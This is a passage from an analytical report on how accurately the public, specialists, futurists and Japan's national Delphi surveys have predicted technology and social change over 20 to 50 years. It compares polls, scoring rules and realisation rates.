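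The good ordering comes entirely from the questions about politics and disease. None of the technologies in the clearly worded questions had arrived by 2025, so we can't tell whether the public would have rated technologies that arrived as more likely than those that didn't. If we count remote work as having arrived, the result is discouraging, because fewer people expected it than expected any of the four developments that didn't happen.

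### The verdict in the press

CNN (2025) called some of the predictions "surprisingly prescient". When Rumpf (2025) later retold the story for the news site Mediaite in *'Deadly New Disease'*, the headline omitted the word "some".

CNN listed five successes (the Black president, gay marriage, the new disease, and the doubts about space travel and aliens) and three failures (the woman president, the cancer cure and routine life to 100). It left out two other failures, the AIDS cure and the end of stores, and another success, mass transit. The majority was right on eight of the thirteen questions in the table, while answering no to every question would have been right on ten.

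CNN also put crime among the "less quantifiable" questions, although the FBI publishes crime rates every year. According to Evans and Saad, 57% expected the crime rate to be worse in 2025. Violent crime has fallen by more than a third since 1998. It had already been falling for several years by the time of Gallup's poll, so anyone who extended the trend would have predicted the direction correctly.

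Some of the correct predictions were easy. Doubting that aliens would make contact took no foresight, and "a deadly new disease" is so broad that SARS met the description by 2003, long before COVID-19. Scientists had identified several new deadly viruses in the years before the poll, including a hantavirus in the American Southwest in 1993 and a bird flu that killed people in Hong Kong in 1997. Someone who knew that record would have thought another one within 27 years almost certain. Pew Research Center asked a harder question in 1999: whether there would be an epidemic worse than AIDS within 50 years. Only 56% thought it at least probable. Measured by deaths, that has not happened yet. AIDS has killed more than 40 million people, while the World Health Organization estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic killed about 15 million in 2020 and 2021.

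Journalists also changed the questions when they reported them. Newser's *Here's What Americans in 1998 Got Right About 2025* (2026) says 65% correctly predicted that most people would be self-employed. Gallup's figure is 34%, so the 65% are presumably those who said it would not happen. Axios' *Prognosticating in 1999* (2026), an article about the Pew survey, reports that 64% predicted a terrorist attack on the United States, then mentions the attacks of 11 September 2001. Pew had asked about a major attack "involving biological or chemical weapons", and the hijackers used neither. The mistake is understandable because Pew's own summary, *Optimism Reigns, Technology Plays Key Role* (1999), had already left out the weapons.

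The press verdict also lacks a comparison with specialists. Gallup and *USA Today* did not put the questions to a panel of engineers, doctors or political scientists, so we don't know whether they would have done better than the public. Specialists who wrote about online shopping at the time disagreed with each other, as a collection of early internet predictions at Elon University shows. In 1994 Larry Press, a professor of computer information systems, wrote that online shopping might change employment over the coming century as much as the move out of agriculture had. In a 1995 article, Clifford Stoll, who wrote a sceptical book about the internet, scoffed at the idea that stores would become obsolete and pointed out that his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the entire internet did in a month. He was right that stores would survive, but one of his reasons was that there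 was no trustworthy way to send money online, and companies solved that problem within a few years.

### Moon landings, colds and cures

Older polls show the public making the opposite mistake as well. The Roper Center's *Polls of Future Past* (2015) draws on an archive of American polls going back to the 1930s. In 1949, only 15% of Americans told Gallup that people would reach the Moon within 50 years. By 1955 the share had more than doubled. By 1959, after the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite, more than half expected a landing within 20 years, and it happened ten years later. The public was badly wrong when spaceflight was hard to imagine, and became right once rockets were in the news. The no-change forecast would have been wrong in all three years.

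The public has more often been too hopeful about medicine. In 1965, 48% expected a cure for the common cold within 20 years. In 1989, four years after that deadline, Gallup found that only 23% expected one by 2000, so people sometimes learn from disappointment. In a 1996 *Newsweek* poll about 2006, 80% expected a male birth-control pill, 58% expected to control weight by manipulating "the fat gene", and 57% expected replacement organs grown for patients. There was no male pill in 2006, and there is still none in 2026. A few patients had received bladders grown from their own cells by 2006, but nobody could get a heart or kidney that way.

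The weight question shows why a forecast should specify the result and not the method. Millions of people now control their weight with medicine, but the drugs imitate a gut hormone and don't alter genes. A respondent could have correctly predicted "an effective drug against obesity by 2026" without knowing any biology.

These polls and the three health items from 1998 fit the pattern of over-expecting cures. The word "cure" probably explains part of it. By 1998 new drug combinations had sharply reduced deaths from AIDS, and more cancer patients were surviving than 20 years earlier. The share of American cancer patients alive after five years has continued to rise, from about 63% in the mid-1990s to about 70% now. A respondent who expected this kind of progress could answer only yes or no, and yes may have felt closer to the truth. But a prediction of a cure is still wrong if only better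 treatment arrives, and governments or investors who relied on it would have made costly mistakes.

Outside medicine, Roper Center found the public less consistently biased towards innovation. In a 1999 poll for the National Consumers League, 63% believed that computers and telephones would be wireless by 2020, and they were broadly right. Mobile phones were already spreading quickly in 1999, so respondents only had to expect the trend to continue. Other answers are too vague to score. In 1949, when 6% of Americans had a television at home, 62% told Gallup that television would "someday" replace radio in the home. Television took over the evenings, but radio survived, and "someday" has no deadline. Roper Center chose its examples for a popular article about surprises and disappointments, so they show that the public errs in both directions but not how often.

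### What people expect by 2050 and 2064

Pew Research Center's surveys of 1999, 2010 and 2014 show how people react to a longer time horizon, though not all of them can be scored yet. In 1999, about half a year after Gallup's interviews, Pew asked about many of the same developments, but over 50 years instead of 27.

| Development | By 2025 (Gallup, 1998) | Within 50 years (Pew, 1999) |
|---|---|---|
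| Cure for cancer | 59% | 81% |
| Cure for AIDS | 60% | 79% |
| Woman president | 66% | 80% |
| Black president | 69% | 76% |
| Contact with aliens | 26% | 27% |

Respondents appear to have taken the date into account, as sensible forecasters would. They thought more time made a cure more likely but made little difference to aliens. Pew's answer scale may also have raised the share expecting a cure, since it let people say "probably" where Gallup's respondents had to commit themselves. But if the scale alone were responsible, the share expecting aliens should have risen too.

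The answers also depended on respondents' general mood. Pew Research Center found that more than 80% of people who were optimistic about America's future expected cures for cancer and AIDS, compared with 68% and 70% of pessimists, respectively. *Questioning the Future* (2002) describes the polls of that period as repeated measurements of the national "mood". Gallup noticed in the early 2000s that people's predictions of the country's most important problem in 25 years shifted with current circumstances.

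Pew Research Center's *Science, Technology and the Environment* (2010) reports that by 2010, when the country was coming out of a recession, belief in a cancer cure by mid-century had fallen from 81% to 71%, and belief in a Mars landing from 76% to 63%. These declines could reflect gloom or good forecasting, since 11 of the 50 years had passed without either event. Over the same period, the share expecting the earth to get warmer fell from 76% to 66%, which is harder to excuse because the planet had kept warming. Party loyalty had come to influence this forecast, as the share fell from 68% to 48% among Republicans but hardly changed among Democrats.

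Most of the predictions from 2010 and 2014 have decades left to run, so "no" in the next table means "not yet".

| Pew item | Expected it | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Asked in 2010, by 2050** | | |
| Computers converse like humans | 81% | Yes |
| Most energy from sources other than coal, oil and gas | 74% | No; fossil fuels supply about four-fifths of American energy |
| Cure for cancer | 71% | No |
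| Artificial limbs outperform natural ones | 66% | No, except at a few special tasks |
| No more printed newspapers; no more paper money | 64%; 63% | Both survive |
| Astronauts on Mars | 63% | No |
| End of petrol car production | 54% | No; about a quarter of new cars worldwide plug in |
| Ordinary people travel in space | 53% | Arguable; a few passengers were not rich |
| Cloning brings back an extinct species | 51% | Arguable; a cloned Pyrenean ibex lived for minutes in 2003 |
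| Evidence of life elsewhere; cloned humans | 50%; 48% | Neither |
| Brain scans reveal thoughts | 42% | Partly; researchers can recover the gist of a story from a cooperative volunteer |
| **Asked in 2014, by 2064** | | |
| Custom-made organs from a laboratory | 81% | No |
| Computers make art as well as people | 51% | Arguable |
| Teleportation; colonies on other planets; control of the weather | 39%; 33%; 19% | None |

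The clearest success is the prediction about conversation, the most widely shared technological prediction in the 2010 survey. In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges held five-minute text chats with a person and with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model instructed to play a character. They took the model for the human 73% of the time. The prediction therefore came true 25 years early. People surveyed in 2014 were far more confident about laboratory-grown organs than about computer art, but computer art has come much further.

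On art, Pew Research Center's interviewers asked whether computers would be "as effective as people at creating important works of art", according to the questionnaire. Pew's *U.S. Views of Technology and the Future* words this differently, reporting that 51% expected computers to create art "indistinguishable from that produced by humans". The prediction as reported has largely come true, at least for short works. In a 2024 experiment by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, ordinary readers trying to tell ChatGPT's poems from those of famous poets were right 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. But readers can mistake a machine's poem for a human's without agreeing that it is important, and critics will probably still disagree about that in 2064.

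Pew did not compare the public with specialists, but it did break down some answers by education. Graduates were more doubtful than others about several dramatic predictions. In 2010, 31% of them expected brain scans to reveal thoughts, compared with 50% of people who had not attended college, and they were ten points less likely than non-graduates to expect a Mars landing. But people who had attended college were slightly more confident than average about laboratory-grown organs. Among graduates, 59% said that computer art would not happen within 50 years, compared with 45% of the public as a whole. Twelve years later, the graduates' doubts about computer art look less well founded than the public's hopes. Few of these graduates will have studied computing, however, so their answers don't show how people working in the field would have responded.

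## Specialists' technology forecasts scored 20 to 33 years later

Nobody put Gallup's 1998 questions to specialists, so we have to use other forecasts to find out how accurately knowledgeable people predict over such a period. Researchers have checked which old predictions by strategists, analysts and military officers came true. If these people could barely forecast technology 20 or 30 years ahead, we could hardly expect a random sample of adults to do better.

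In 1967 Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked a panel to judge the list. The panel found about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications correct, but less than about half in every other field, such as health, materials, defence and aerospace. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports an overall figure of about 45%.

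*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) evaluates 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020, taken from five 1990s sources. Ten senior US Army scientists rated how far each had come true, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (entirely), and the average rating was 0.76.

A third study, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), seems to contradict this. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues collected forecasts of when particular events would happen from many documents and checked them. About 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those for 11 years or more. They excluded horizons of more than 20 years as outliers, so the 14% covers forecasts that should have been easier than the military ones.

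### What counts as coming true

Suppose a forecaster said in 1990 that an army would have an unmanned tank in 2020. Fye and colleagues allow an error of 30% of the time horizon in either direction. For this 30-year forecast the margin is nine years, so the tank must arrive between 2011 and 2029. Kott and Perconti count the forecast as correct if the tank is available by 2020.

| The tank arrives in | Fye and colleagues | Kott and Perconti |
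|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Wrong | Right |
| 2015 | Right | Right |
| 2025 | Right | Wrong |
| 2035 | Wrong | Wrong |

Each rule suits a different purpose. An army planning its defences for 2020 needs to know what will exist by then, and a tank that arrives earlier than forecast is still a threat. A manufacturer building a factory for a market expected in 2020 needs more accurate timing, because it may be ruined if competitors have been selling the product since 2008.

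The same set of forecasts can produce both results. For example, if 100 technologies are forecast in 1990 for 2020, and 62 arrive before 2011, 14 arrive between 2011 and 2020, and 24 never arrive, Kott and Perconti's rule gives 76% and Fye's gives 14%.

But real forecasts are unlikely to err so heavily in one direction. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters overestimated the waiting time about as often as they underestimated it. If so, no more than about half of the events can have happened by the forecast date. Kott and Perconti's rule on dates would then raise the 14% to 50% at most, and something else must explain the rest of the gap.

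Much of the difference between the studies' results probably comes from how each decided whether a technology had arrived. Kott and Perconti wanted to judge the technology separately from politics, since armies often don't buy a weapon until they need it, so they counted a system as available if a finished version had passed its tests, if it was on sale, or if anyone anywhere was using it, even experimentally. Fye's team looked for the event as the forecaster had described it. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a follow-up by a member of that team, gives the example of flying cars. A forecast that they would exist by 2010 came true, but one that they would be common by then did not.

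Several forecasts would be scored differently under another study's test. Albright's panel put the use of nuclear explosives for excavation and mining among the four worst predictions on Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list. But the Soviet Union set off more than a hundred nuclear explosions for civil purposes between 1965 and 1988, so Kahn and Wiener were right by Kott and Perconti's test. By the same test, the 60% of Americans in Gallup's poll who expected a cure for AIDS were also right, because a handful of patients have been cured. A comparison between the public's record and a specialist's is therefore valid only if both are scored by the same test.

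Albright's scoring combined whether a prediction had come true with how impressive it was, which probably made obvious predictions less likely to count as accurate. According to Muehlhauser, eight judges rated each prediction from 1 ("a truly remarkable prediction that has materialized") through 2 (a good prediction that has materialized) and 3 (not yet) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A prediction counted as accurate if its average was 2 or lower. If seven judges gave a prediction a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, it would fail with an average of 2.125, although seven of the eight thought it had come true. If four judges gave it a 1 and four gave it a 3, it would pass, although half of them thought it had not happened.

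This does not seem to affect the overall figure much. The futurist Andy Hines independently reviewed the same 100 forecasts and found that 49% had clearly occurred by 2000. He thought another 25% were close, so a more generous judge could have reported 74%.

### Whether and when

Fye and colleagues coded nine features of each forecast, including the technology, the country and the type of publication. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts from quantitative methods, such as extending a trend in cost or performance, were more accurate than those from qualitative methods. But the events that experts predicted were the most likely to have happened, on time or not. They conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and that quantitative methods are best for predicting when.

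This division is plausible, because an engineer may know that nothing in physics rules out a device and that several laboratories are close to making one, but the date also depends on budgets, regulators and customers. But the experts may also have chosen safer events to predict. The study compared forecasts by different people about different things, so it can't separate the forecasters' skill from the difficulty of what they predicted.

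The fall from 38% to 14% looks like good evidence that accuracy declines as the forecast horizon lengthens, especially because the scoring rule allows an error of a year and a half on a five-year forecast and six years on a 20-year forecast. If errors grew only in proportion to the horizon, the success rate would stay level, so either they grew faster or more of the distant events never happened.

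Mullins then studied 423 forecasts that all looked ten or more years ahead, including forecasts about population, energy and the economy. Accuracy did not differ between horizons of 10 years, 11 to 20 years and more than 20 years. Both this result and the earlier one could hold if accuracy falls in the first decade and then levels off. But this result counts against the idea that errors keep compounding at a steady rate.

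However, the follow-up is weak evidence for anything. Muehlhauser, who commissioned it for Open Philanthropy, found that its scoring treated almost every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. In 1978, for example, forecasters predicted that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which most people would call close. But the share had reached 55% in 1985, five years early, and the 30% rule allowed an error of only 3.6 years on a 12-year forecast, so the prediction counted as a failure. A 1975 forecast correctly described the antennas that three space communication stations would have in 1985, but the study marked it wrong by 13 years because the antennas had been there since 1972.

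The opposite problem arose with predictions that something would not happen. Many forecasts that did not concern timing received a timing error of zero. Open Philanthropy advises against drawing major conclusions from the study.

### Computers and everything else

All three original studies found that forecasters did better on computing than on most other subjects. Fye and colleagues found this for computers and for autonomous or robotic technologies, but could not explain the difference from their data. Kott and Perconti report the pattern in the most detail.

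| Type of military technology | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensing and collecting information | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons against targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles, aircraft and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons against targets in direct view | 0.50 |

The top three groups are mainly about information, and their 38 statements average 0.87. The other four are mainly about physical effects, and their 43 statements average 0.65. Of the 38 information statements, 36 proved at least half true, compared with 30 of the 43 physical ones. Kott and Perconti calculate that chance would produce such a difference less than one time in 200.

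That calculation assumes that the statements are independent, and many of them are not. For example, the forecasters predicted in separate statements that commanders would see every enemy vehicle on a screen, direct attacks by clicking on icons, and stay connected to the shared picture while moving. Cheap networked computers made all three possible, so the forecasters received credit many times for being right about one large development.

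The physical technologies also look slightly worse than they should because the sources contradicted one another. One said that neither laser weapons nor electromagnetic guns would be available on ground or air vehicles, while others predicted aircraft carrying each. At most two of these four statements can be right, so the group of nine statements about weapons against targets in direct view could not have scored above about 0.78. But leaving out all four would hardly change the gap between 0.87 and 0.65, and Albright found an even larger gap for forecasts from 1967.

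Albright's explanation is that computers and communications had been getting steadily better and cheaper, and that this was already apparent in 1967. If a chip's capacity doubles every two years, it grows about 90,000-fold in 33 years, and if it doubles every two and a half years, it still grows more than 9,000-fold. "Pervasive business use of computers", one of the best-rated predictions on the list, comes true in either case, so a forecaster could get it right despite badly misjudging the rate of improvement.

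The usual scoring method also raises the scores of computing forecasts, because it counts a prediction as correct if the technology arrives by the deadline, however early. Computing forecasts can therefore score 80% while seriously underestimating progress in computing. The economist John Kay, looking back at the same forecasts, thought that people in the 1960s who extended past progress would have expected too much in materials, transport and medicine, and too little only in electronics.

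Neither explanation depends on computing being intangible. Any technology with a long record of falling costs should be easier to forecast, which is why energy researchers have been able to test forecasts of solar panel prices. Human hibernation, for example, has no such record. Kahn and Wiener made separate predictions of hibernation for hours or days and for months or years, and the panel put both among the four worst. Forecasting either one required knowing whether somebody would make a discovery, and Popper's argument would lead us to expect such forecasts to fail.

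### How much foresight the scores contain

A forecast can be correct without showing any foresight if it describes something that already exists. Kott and Perconti's list includes "Computers will be widely used on the battlefield", from a book published in 2000, and a statement that satellites and aircraft such as JSTARS would track enemy forces. Commanders had already used JSTARS, an American radar plane, to track Iraqi columns in 1991, so someone who expected no change would have got the second statement right. Kott and Perconti did not report how many of the 81 technologies already existed when the forecasts appeared, so we can't tell how far the score of 0.76 exceeds that of a no-change forecast.

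Because some predictions were vague, the scores could be too high or too low. Albright's judges disagreed most over predictions such as "New techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills", which is so broad that almost any gym could satisfy it. Kott and Perconti excluded the vaguest statements, but their assessors still had to guess what many of the rest meant. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' doubts. Where a source had said that a technology might be possible if research went well, they recorded it as a prediction that the technology would be available by 2020. This makes it impossible to check calibration, and it may have been unfair to careful authors, who were sometimes marked wrong about things they had never claimed would happen.

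Kahn and Wiener gave some indication of their confidence, writing that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the forecasts on their list. They also listed 25 less likely possibilities, which they described as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". Muehlhauser points out that the upper end of this range is odds of five to one, or 83%, so they presumably gave each of the main 100 a higher chance than that. If they gave each 90% and 45 came true, their Brier score was 0.45, against 0.25 for saying 50% every time. They may not have meant the percentages so literally, since they also denied that the book was an attempt to predict, but on the natural reading they were very overconfident.

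All ten of Kott and Perconti's assessors were civilian scientists in leading positions in the US Army, and Kott and Perconti both worked at its research laboratory. The assessors knew the subject, but people from one institution are likely to share ideas about what counts as a working system. When the assessors disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view and gave special weight to those they considered most knowledgeable. This method cannot remove an error that the assessors shared.

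Kott and Perconti also report that 89% of the statements pointed to research that had advanced significantly and was still attracting investment. They take this as a sign that the forecasts led research managers in the right direction. But armies choose what to invest in partly on the basis of such forecasts. A field can also attract money for decades without producing what its supporters promised, so forecasts of fusion power from the 1950s would pass this test.

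Kott and Perconti published their results in December 2018, more than a year before the date most of the forecasts were for, and a few forecasts were for 2025. Some technologies they marked as missing may have arrived in time, while a forecast that battery-driven battlefield vehicles would not be available could still have turned out wrong. Only a handful of forecasts were negative like this one, so early scoring probably made the forecasters look slightly worse, if it made any difference. Early scoring is riskier when people score their own work. In *How accurate are your forecasts*, Hines (2009) assessed a book about 2025 that he had helped to write in 1997, although 2025 was still 16 years away. He has put the accuracy of his own and his colleagues' forecasts at about 67%, well above the 49% he gave Kahn and Wiener.

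None of the three studies counted the technologies that arrived without anyone predicting them. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* gives the example of wireless telephony, whose success surprised even some of its inventors and promoters. If 62 of the 81 military forecasts were right, but 60 equally important technologies appeared that were not on the list, the forecasters would have foreseen only about half of what mattered. Kott and Perconti consider this omission a more serious limitation than any problem with their assessors, because an army that fails to foresee a weapon may first encounter it when an enemy uses it.

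### A novel among the sources

One of Kott and Perconti's five sources was *The War in 2020*, a 1991 adventure novel by Ralph Peters. It supplied 12 statements, including some about the use of drones as scouts and jammers. Another 20 came from a magazine article for general readers that collected forecasts from many places. The remaining sources were a think tank report, a book by a defence analyst and the findings of an Army project.

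Kott and Perconti do not give scores for each source, so we cannot tell from their study whether a novelist forecasts technology as well as a defence analyst. They thought it unfair to compare a novelist, whose main aim was to entertain, with analysts whose careful qualifications they had removed. They mention the novel's "uncanny accuracy" on some technologies, but a few striking successes do not establish how often it was right overall.

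Peters was a US Army intelligence officer stationed in Europe when he wrote the book, and Kott and Perconti suggest that this may explain his successes. In Bolger and Wright's terms, he had substantive expertise. The novel shows that someone who knows the subject can make useful predictions without a formal method or probabilities. Testing whether that knowledge was necessary would require scoring war novels from the same period by novelists without military experience.

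The magazine article may be more relevant to non-specialists. Its readers could have learned in 1996 what specialists expected of 2020 and repeated it to a pollster. A non-specialist who has read a good summary may give the same answer as an expert without being able to tell when the expert is likely to be wrong.

### The dispute over futurists

Muehlhauser's review for Open Philanthropy gives three more reasons why we can learn little from old forecasts, besides vague wording, missing data, unstated confidence and the lack of a baseline. Forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, and he found no sign that anyone connected with the most prominent long-range studies had ever checked them. Researchers also didn't assign forecasters to methods at random, so we can't tell whether a successful method was better or only attracted better forecasters. Finally, a grant-maker's questions may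 be quite different from those in the old records.

Forecasters can fix some of this in advance. On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, artificial intelligence and space travel. In *Predictions Scorecard*, Brooks (2019) explains that he intends to score them publicly every year and leave the original text unchanged. The last prediction is for 2050, so the record will not be complete until then.

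In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, drew a more hopeful conclusion from the old records. He had argued that advanced AI could make this century the most important in history, and critics had replied that nobody can predict so far ahead. He asked Arb Research, a small consultancy, to score the non-fiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. These three science fiction writers had scientific or engineering training but wrote about many subjects outside their specialties. The figures below cover predictions for at least 30 years ahead, and the last two columns differ only in how they treat the unclear cases.

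| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out unclear cases | Share right, counting them as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use telephone screens to study documents and photographs. But he wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the surface. Karnofsky calls Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's really bad. He says forecasters often get 40 to 50% of interesting predictions right, but present them with far too much confidence. He thinks the predictions still have value, since a reader can discount the overconfidence.

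Dan Luu, a software engineer, replied in September 2022 with *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*. He scored futurists from a list on Wikipedia and found that Ray Kurzweil, known for predicting ever faster progress in computing, was right 7% of the time, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. Kurzweil has claimed 86%, but when Luu scored the list of predictions that one of Kurzweil's supporters had cited as evidence for that claim, he judged only 4 of 59 correct.

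Luu accuses Karnofsky of rounding up by leaving near misses out of the calculation instead of counting them as misses. He also found that Arb had marked some passages as "unambiguously right" that predicted nothing. In one, Asimov only asked whether computers might make sport too predictable to be interesting. Not all of Arb's mistakes favoured the writers, however. When Karnofsky posted the article on the forum LessWrong, a reader questioned why Heinlein's 1949 prediction of space travel in much less than 50 years counted as wrong.

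Arb's ratings of difficulty are also doubtful. Clarke was right on 58% of the predictions Arb rated difficult, but on only 47% of all his predictions. Asimov also did slightly better on difficult predictions than he did overall. If the ratings were sound, we would expect the opposite. One explanation is that the scorers, who knew what had happened, were more inclined to rate a prediction difficult when it had come true. Heinlein got only one of 17 difficult predictions right, so this effect can't have been uniform.

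Luu is right that the scoring was generous, but a stricter count would still not show whether the forecasts were good. A 35% success rate could be excellent if only one in twenty such ideas usually comes true, or poor if half of them do. Karnofsky admits that there is no clear benchmark and relies on his own impression of how hard the predictions were. Luu's low percentages also lack a benchmark, although Kurzweil's correct predictions, such as the continued use of hearing implants, do seem rather easy.

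Luu also argues that accurate forecasters understand their subject deeply, while futurists apply one big idea to everything. Kurzweil expected progress in computing to accelerate when, according to Luu, even undergraduates were learning why the existing trend would soon be hard to sustain. Dixon correctly foresaw that telephone lines would become cheaper, but wrongly concluded that households would have many of them. Luu contrasts these failures with the 2004 predictions of Steve Yegge, a programmer who got about half of them right, and with Microsoft's internal memos about the internet from the 1990s.

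This is the most direct claim in these records that specialists have an advantage, but the evidence is thin. Luu acknowledges that he chose the successful forecasters from memory, and people remember those who turned out to be right. Yegge mostly predicted five to ten years ahead, and the Microsoft memos gave no dates that Luu could score. Kurzweil was also a specialist in at least one of his subjects. In 1982 he founded a company to build a voice-activated typewriter and expected to have one by 1985, but Luu judges that speech recognition was not good enough until about 2013. To measure what specialist knowledge adds, researchers need people with different amounts of it to answer the same questions at the same time.

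## National Delphi surveys and what self-rated expertise shows

Japan's national surveys allow something close to this comparison. About every five years since 1971, the government has asked one thousand to several thousand specialists when particular technologies will arrive, usually looking 30 years ahead. In the best-documented of these surveys, respondents also rated their own knowledge of each technology, so the dates given by people who work on it can be compared with those given by people who have only read about it.

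### How the surveys work

The surveys use the Delphi method, which became widely known through RAND's 1964 study, Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*. Gordon and Helmer sent four questionnaires to each of six panels, on subjects such as automation, space and population. The panel on scientific breakthroughs listed possible breakthroughs and then estimated when each would happen. Gordon and Helmer asked members who gave unusually early or late dates to explain their reasons. Because the answers were anonymous, a member's reputation gave their opinion no extra weight.

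*The Sixth Technology Forecast Survey* (1997), from Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), describes a national Delphi survey. In 1996 committees of specialists wrote 1,072 topics in 14 fields. Each topic named one advance and the stage it would reach, such as "development", which meant roughly that a first prototype worked, or "widespread use", which meant that it had become common. The committees also recommended most of the respondents. Respondents forecast when each topic would be realized by choosing a five-year period up to 2025, "2026 or later", "will not be realized" or "do not know". They also rated its importance to Japan and said which countries were leading, how the government should help and what harm might follow. Four months later they received the same questions with the first results, and 3,586 people replied. Of these, 98% were men and 82%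 worked in research.

The official forecast for a topic is the median of the dates respondents gave. It excludes those who answered "will not be realized", which can make a doubtful group look hopeful. For example, 40% of respondents thought that completely paperless offices would never be widespread, but the official forecast was 2009. Counting those respondents as giving the latest possible date would have moved the median to the date by which about five-sixths of the others expected paperless offices.

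The second round made the dates 0.7 years later on average and narrowed the spread of answers by a quarter. Yokoo and Koshiba found in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* that the second round of a later survey moved the dates for about a fifth of the topics two or three years later. NISTEP itself notes that respondents who are unsure tend to join the majority, so a narrower spread shows that the answers agree more, not necessarily that they are more accurate.

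The importance ratings are attitudes, and they change with the news. Between the fifth survey and the sixth, the number of information technologies among the 100 highest-rated topics rose from 10 to 24 as the internet spread. The number of earthquake topics rose from four to eight after the 1995 Kobe earthquake, which killed more than 6,000 people. The science journalist Koiwai (2026) reports that only one of the five highest-rated topics in the latest survey was in the top ten in 2021.

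The latest survey extends to 2055. According to NISTEP's 2024 overview, members of the public were among those asked what future they want for Japan, while specialists answered the questions about science and technology. NISTEP's invitation to respondents (2024) lists about 836 topics for which specialists were asked to estimate dates. This division is reasonable if non-specialists have nothing to add on dates, but the survey cannot test whether they do.

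### What "70% realised" means

Specialists have checked the early forecasts several times. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that about 70% of the topics from the first five surveys had come true at least partly by the end of 2009. But when assessors checked each survey about 20 years later, more topics had come true partly than fully. The figures below come from the Institute for Future Technology's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), except those for 1977, which come from NISTEP.

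| Survey published in | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 21% | 42% | 37% |
| 1982 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The share fully realised falls by almost two-thirds, but the combined rate does not show this because it stays between 63% and 71%.

The questions became harder, so the fall doesn't show that Japanese specialists became worse at forecasting. The Institute for Future Technology, which helps run the surveys, classed 24% of the 1971 topics as short-term, but only 2% of the 1992 ones. The later surveys also had more topics about widespread use, which depends on society as well as engineers. Assessors often gave these topics the middle mark.

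Assessors counted a topic as partly realised if some of it had happened, or if it was so loosely worded that it had come true on one reading but not another. This rule can be very generous. One topic from 1992 predicted that human efforts would "facilitate a balance in the heat budget of the earth". Assessors called it partly realised in 2009, although the planet was still warming.

The choice also affects which fields look predictable. NISTEP scored the first two surveys by field in 1996.

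| Field | 1971 survey: fully / partly / not | 1977 survey: fully / partly / not |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 34 / 30 / 35% | 42 / 23 / 36% |
| Space | 35 / 22 / 43% | 44 / 50 / 6% |
| Food | 29 / 48 / 23% | 26 / 46 / 28% |
| Health and medicine | 19 / 63 / 18% | 17 / 66 / 17% |
| Environment | 10 / 50 / 40% | 6 / 49 / 45% |
| Energy | 13 / 13 / 75% | 14 / 10 / 76% |
| Transport | 10 / 15 / 75% | 5 / 35 / 60% |
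| All topics scored | 26 / 38 / 36% | 21 / 42 / 37% |

If only full successes count, information technology does much better than medicine, as the American forecasts that Albright and others scored would suggest. If partial successes count too, medicine does better, with 82% against 65% in the 1971 survey. Energy and transport do badly by either measure. The specialists who answered in 1977 had just lived through an oil crisis, and many of the energy topics were about replacing oil. When the price of oil settled down, technologies such as turning coal into liquid fuel cost too much to be worth using, which knowing the chemistry would not have helped anyone foresee.

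NISTEP left out topics dated after 1996 unless they had already come true. This could have inflated the combined rates, but it made almost no difference. If we leave out every topic dated after 1995, the rates are still 64% and 63%.

The newest results cover the surveys of the 1990s. In its *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), the Institute for Future Technology assessed 1,596 topics. Most came from the sixth and seventh surveys, and 147 were topics from the fifth that earlier assessors had marked as unrealised. Researchers looked for press releases and news articles, asked NISTEP's network of experts about the unclear cases, and left the rest to experienced forecasters. About 70% of the topics had been at least partly realised. The institute's annual report doesn't separate full successes from partial ones, so we can't tell whether the share fully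 realised has kept falling.

### What the dates were worth

A survey's success rate depends heavily on which topics its committee chose. NISTEP's results for the 1971 survey provide a better test, because they show whether the topics respondents expected soonest were also the most likely to have happened by 1996.

| Date forecast in 1971 | Topics | Fully realised by 1996 | At least partly realised by 1996 |
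|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1980 | 29 | 45% | 86% |
| 1981–1985 | 212 | 37% | 76% |
| 1986–1990 | 244 | 20% | 59% |
| 1991–1995 | 75 | 9% | 35% |
| 1996–2000 | 47 | 9% | 26% |
| 2001 or later | 37 | 3% | 22% |

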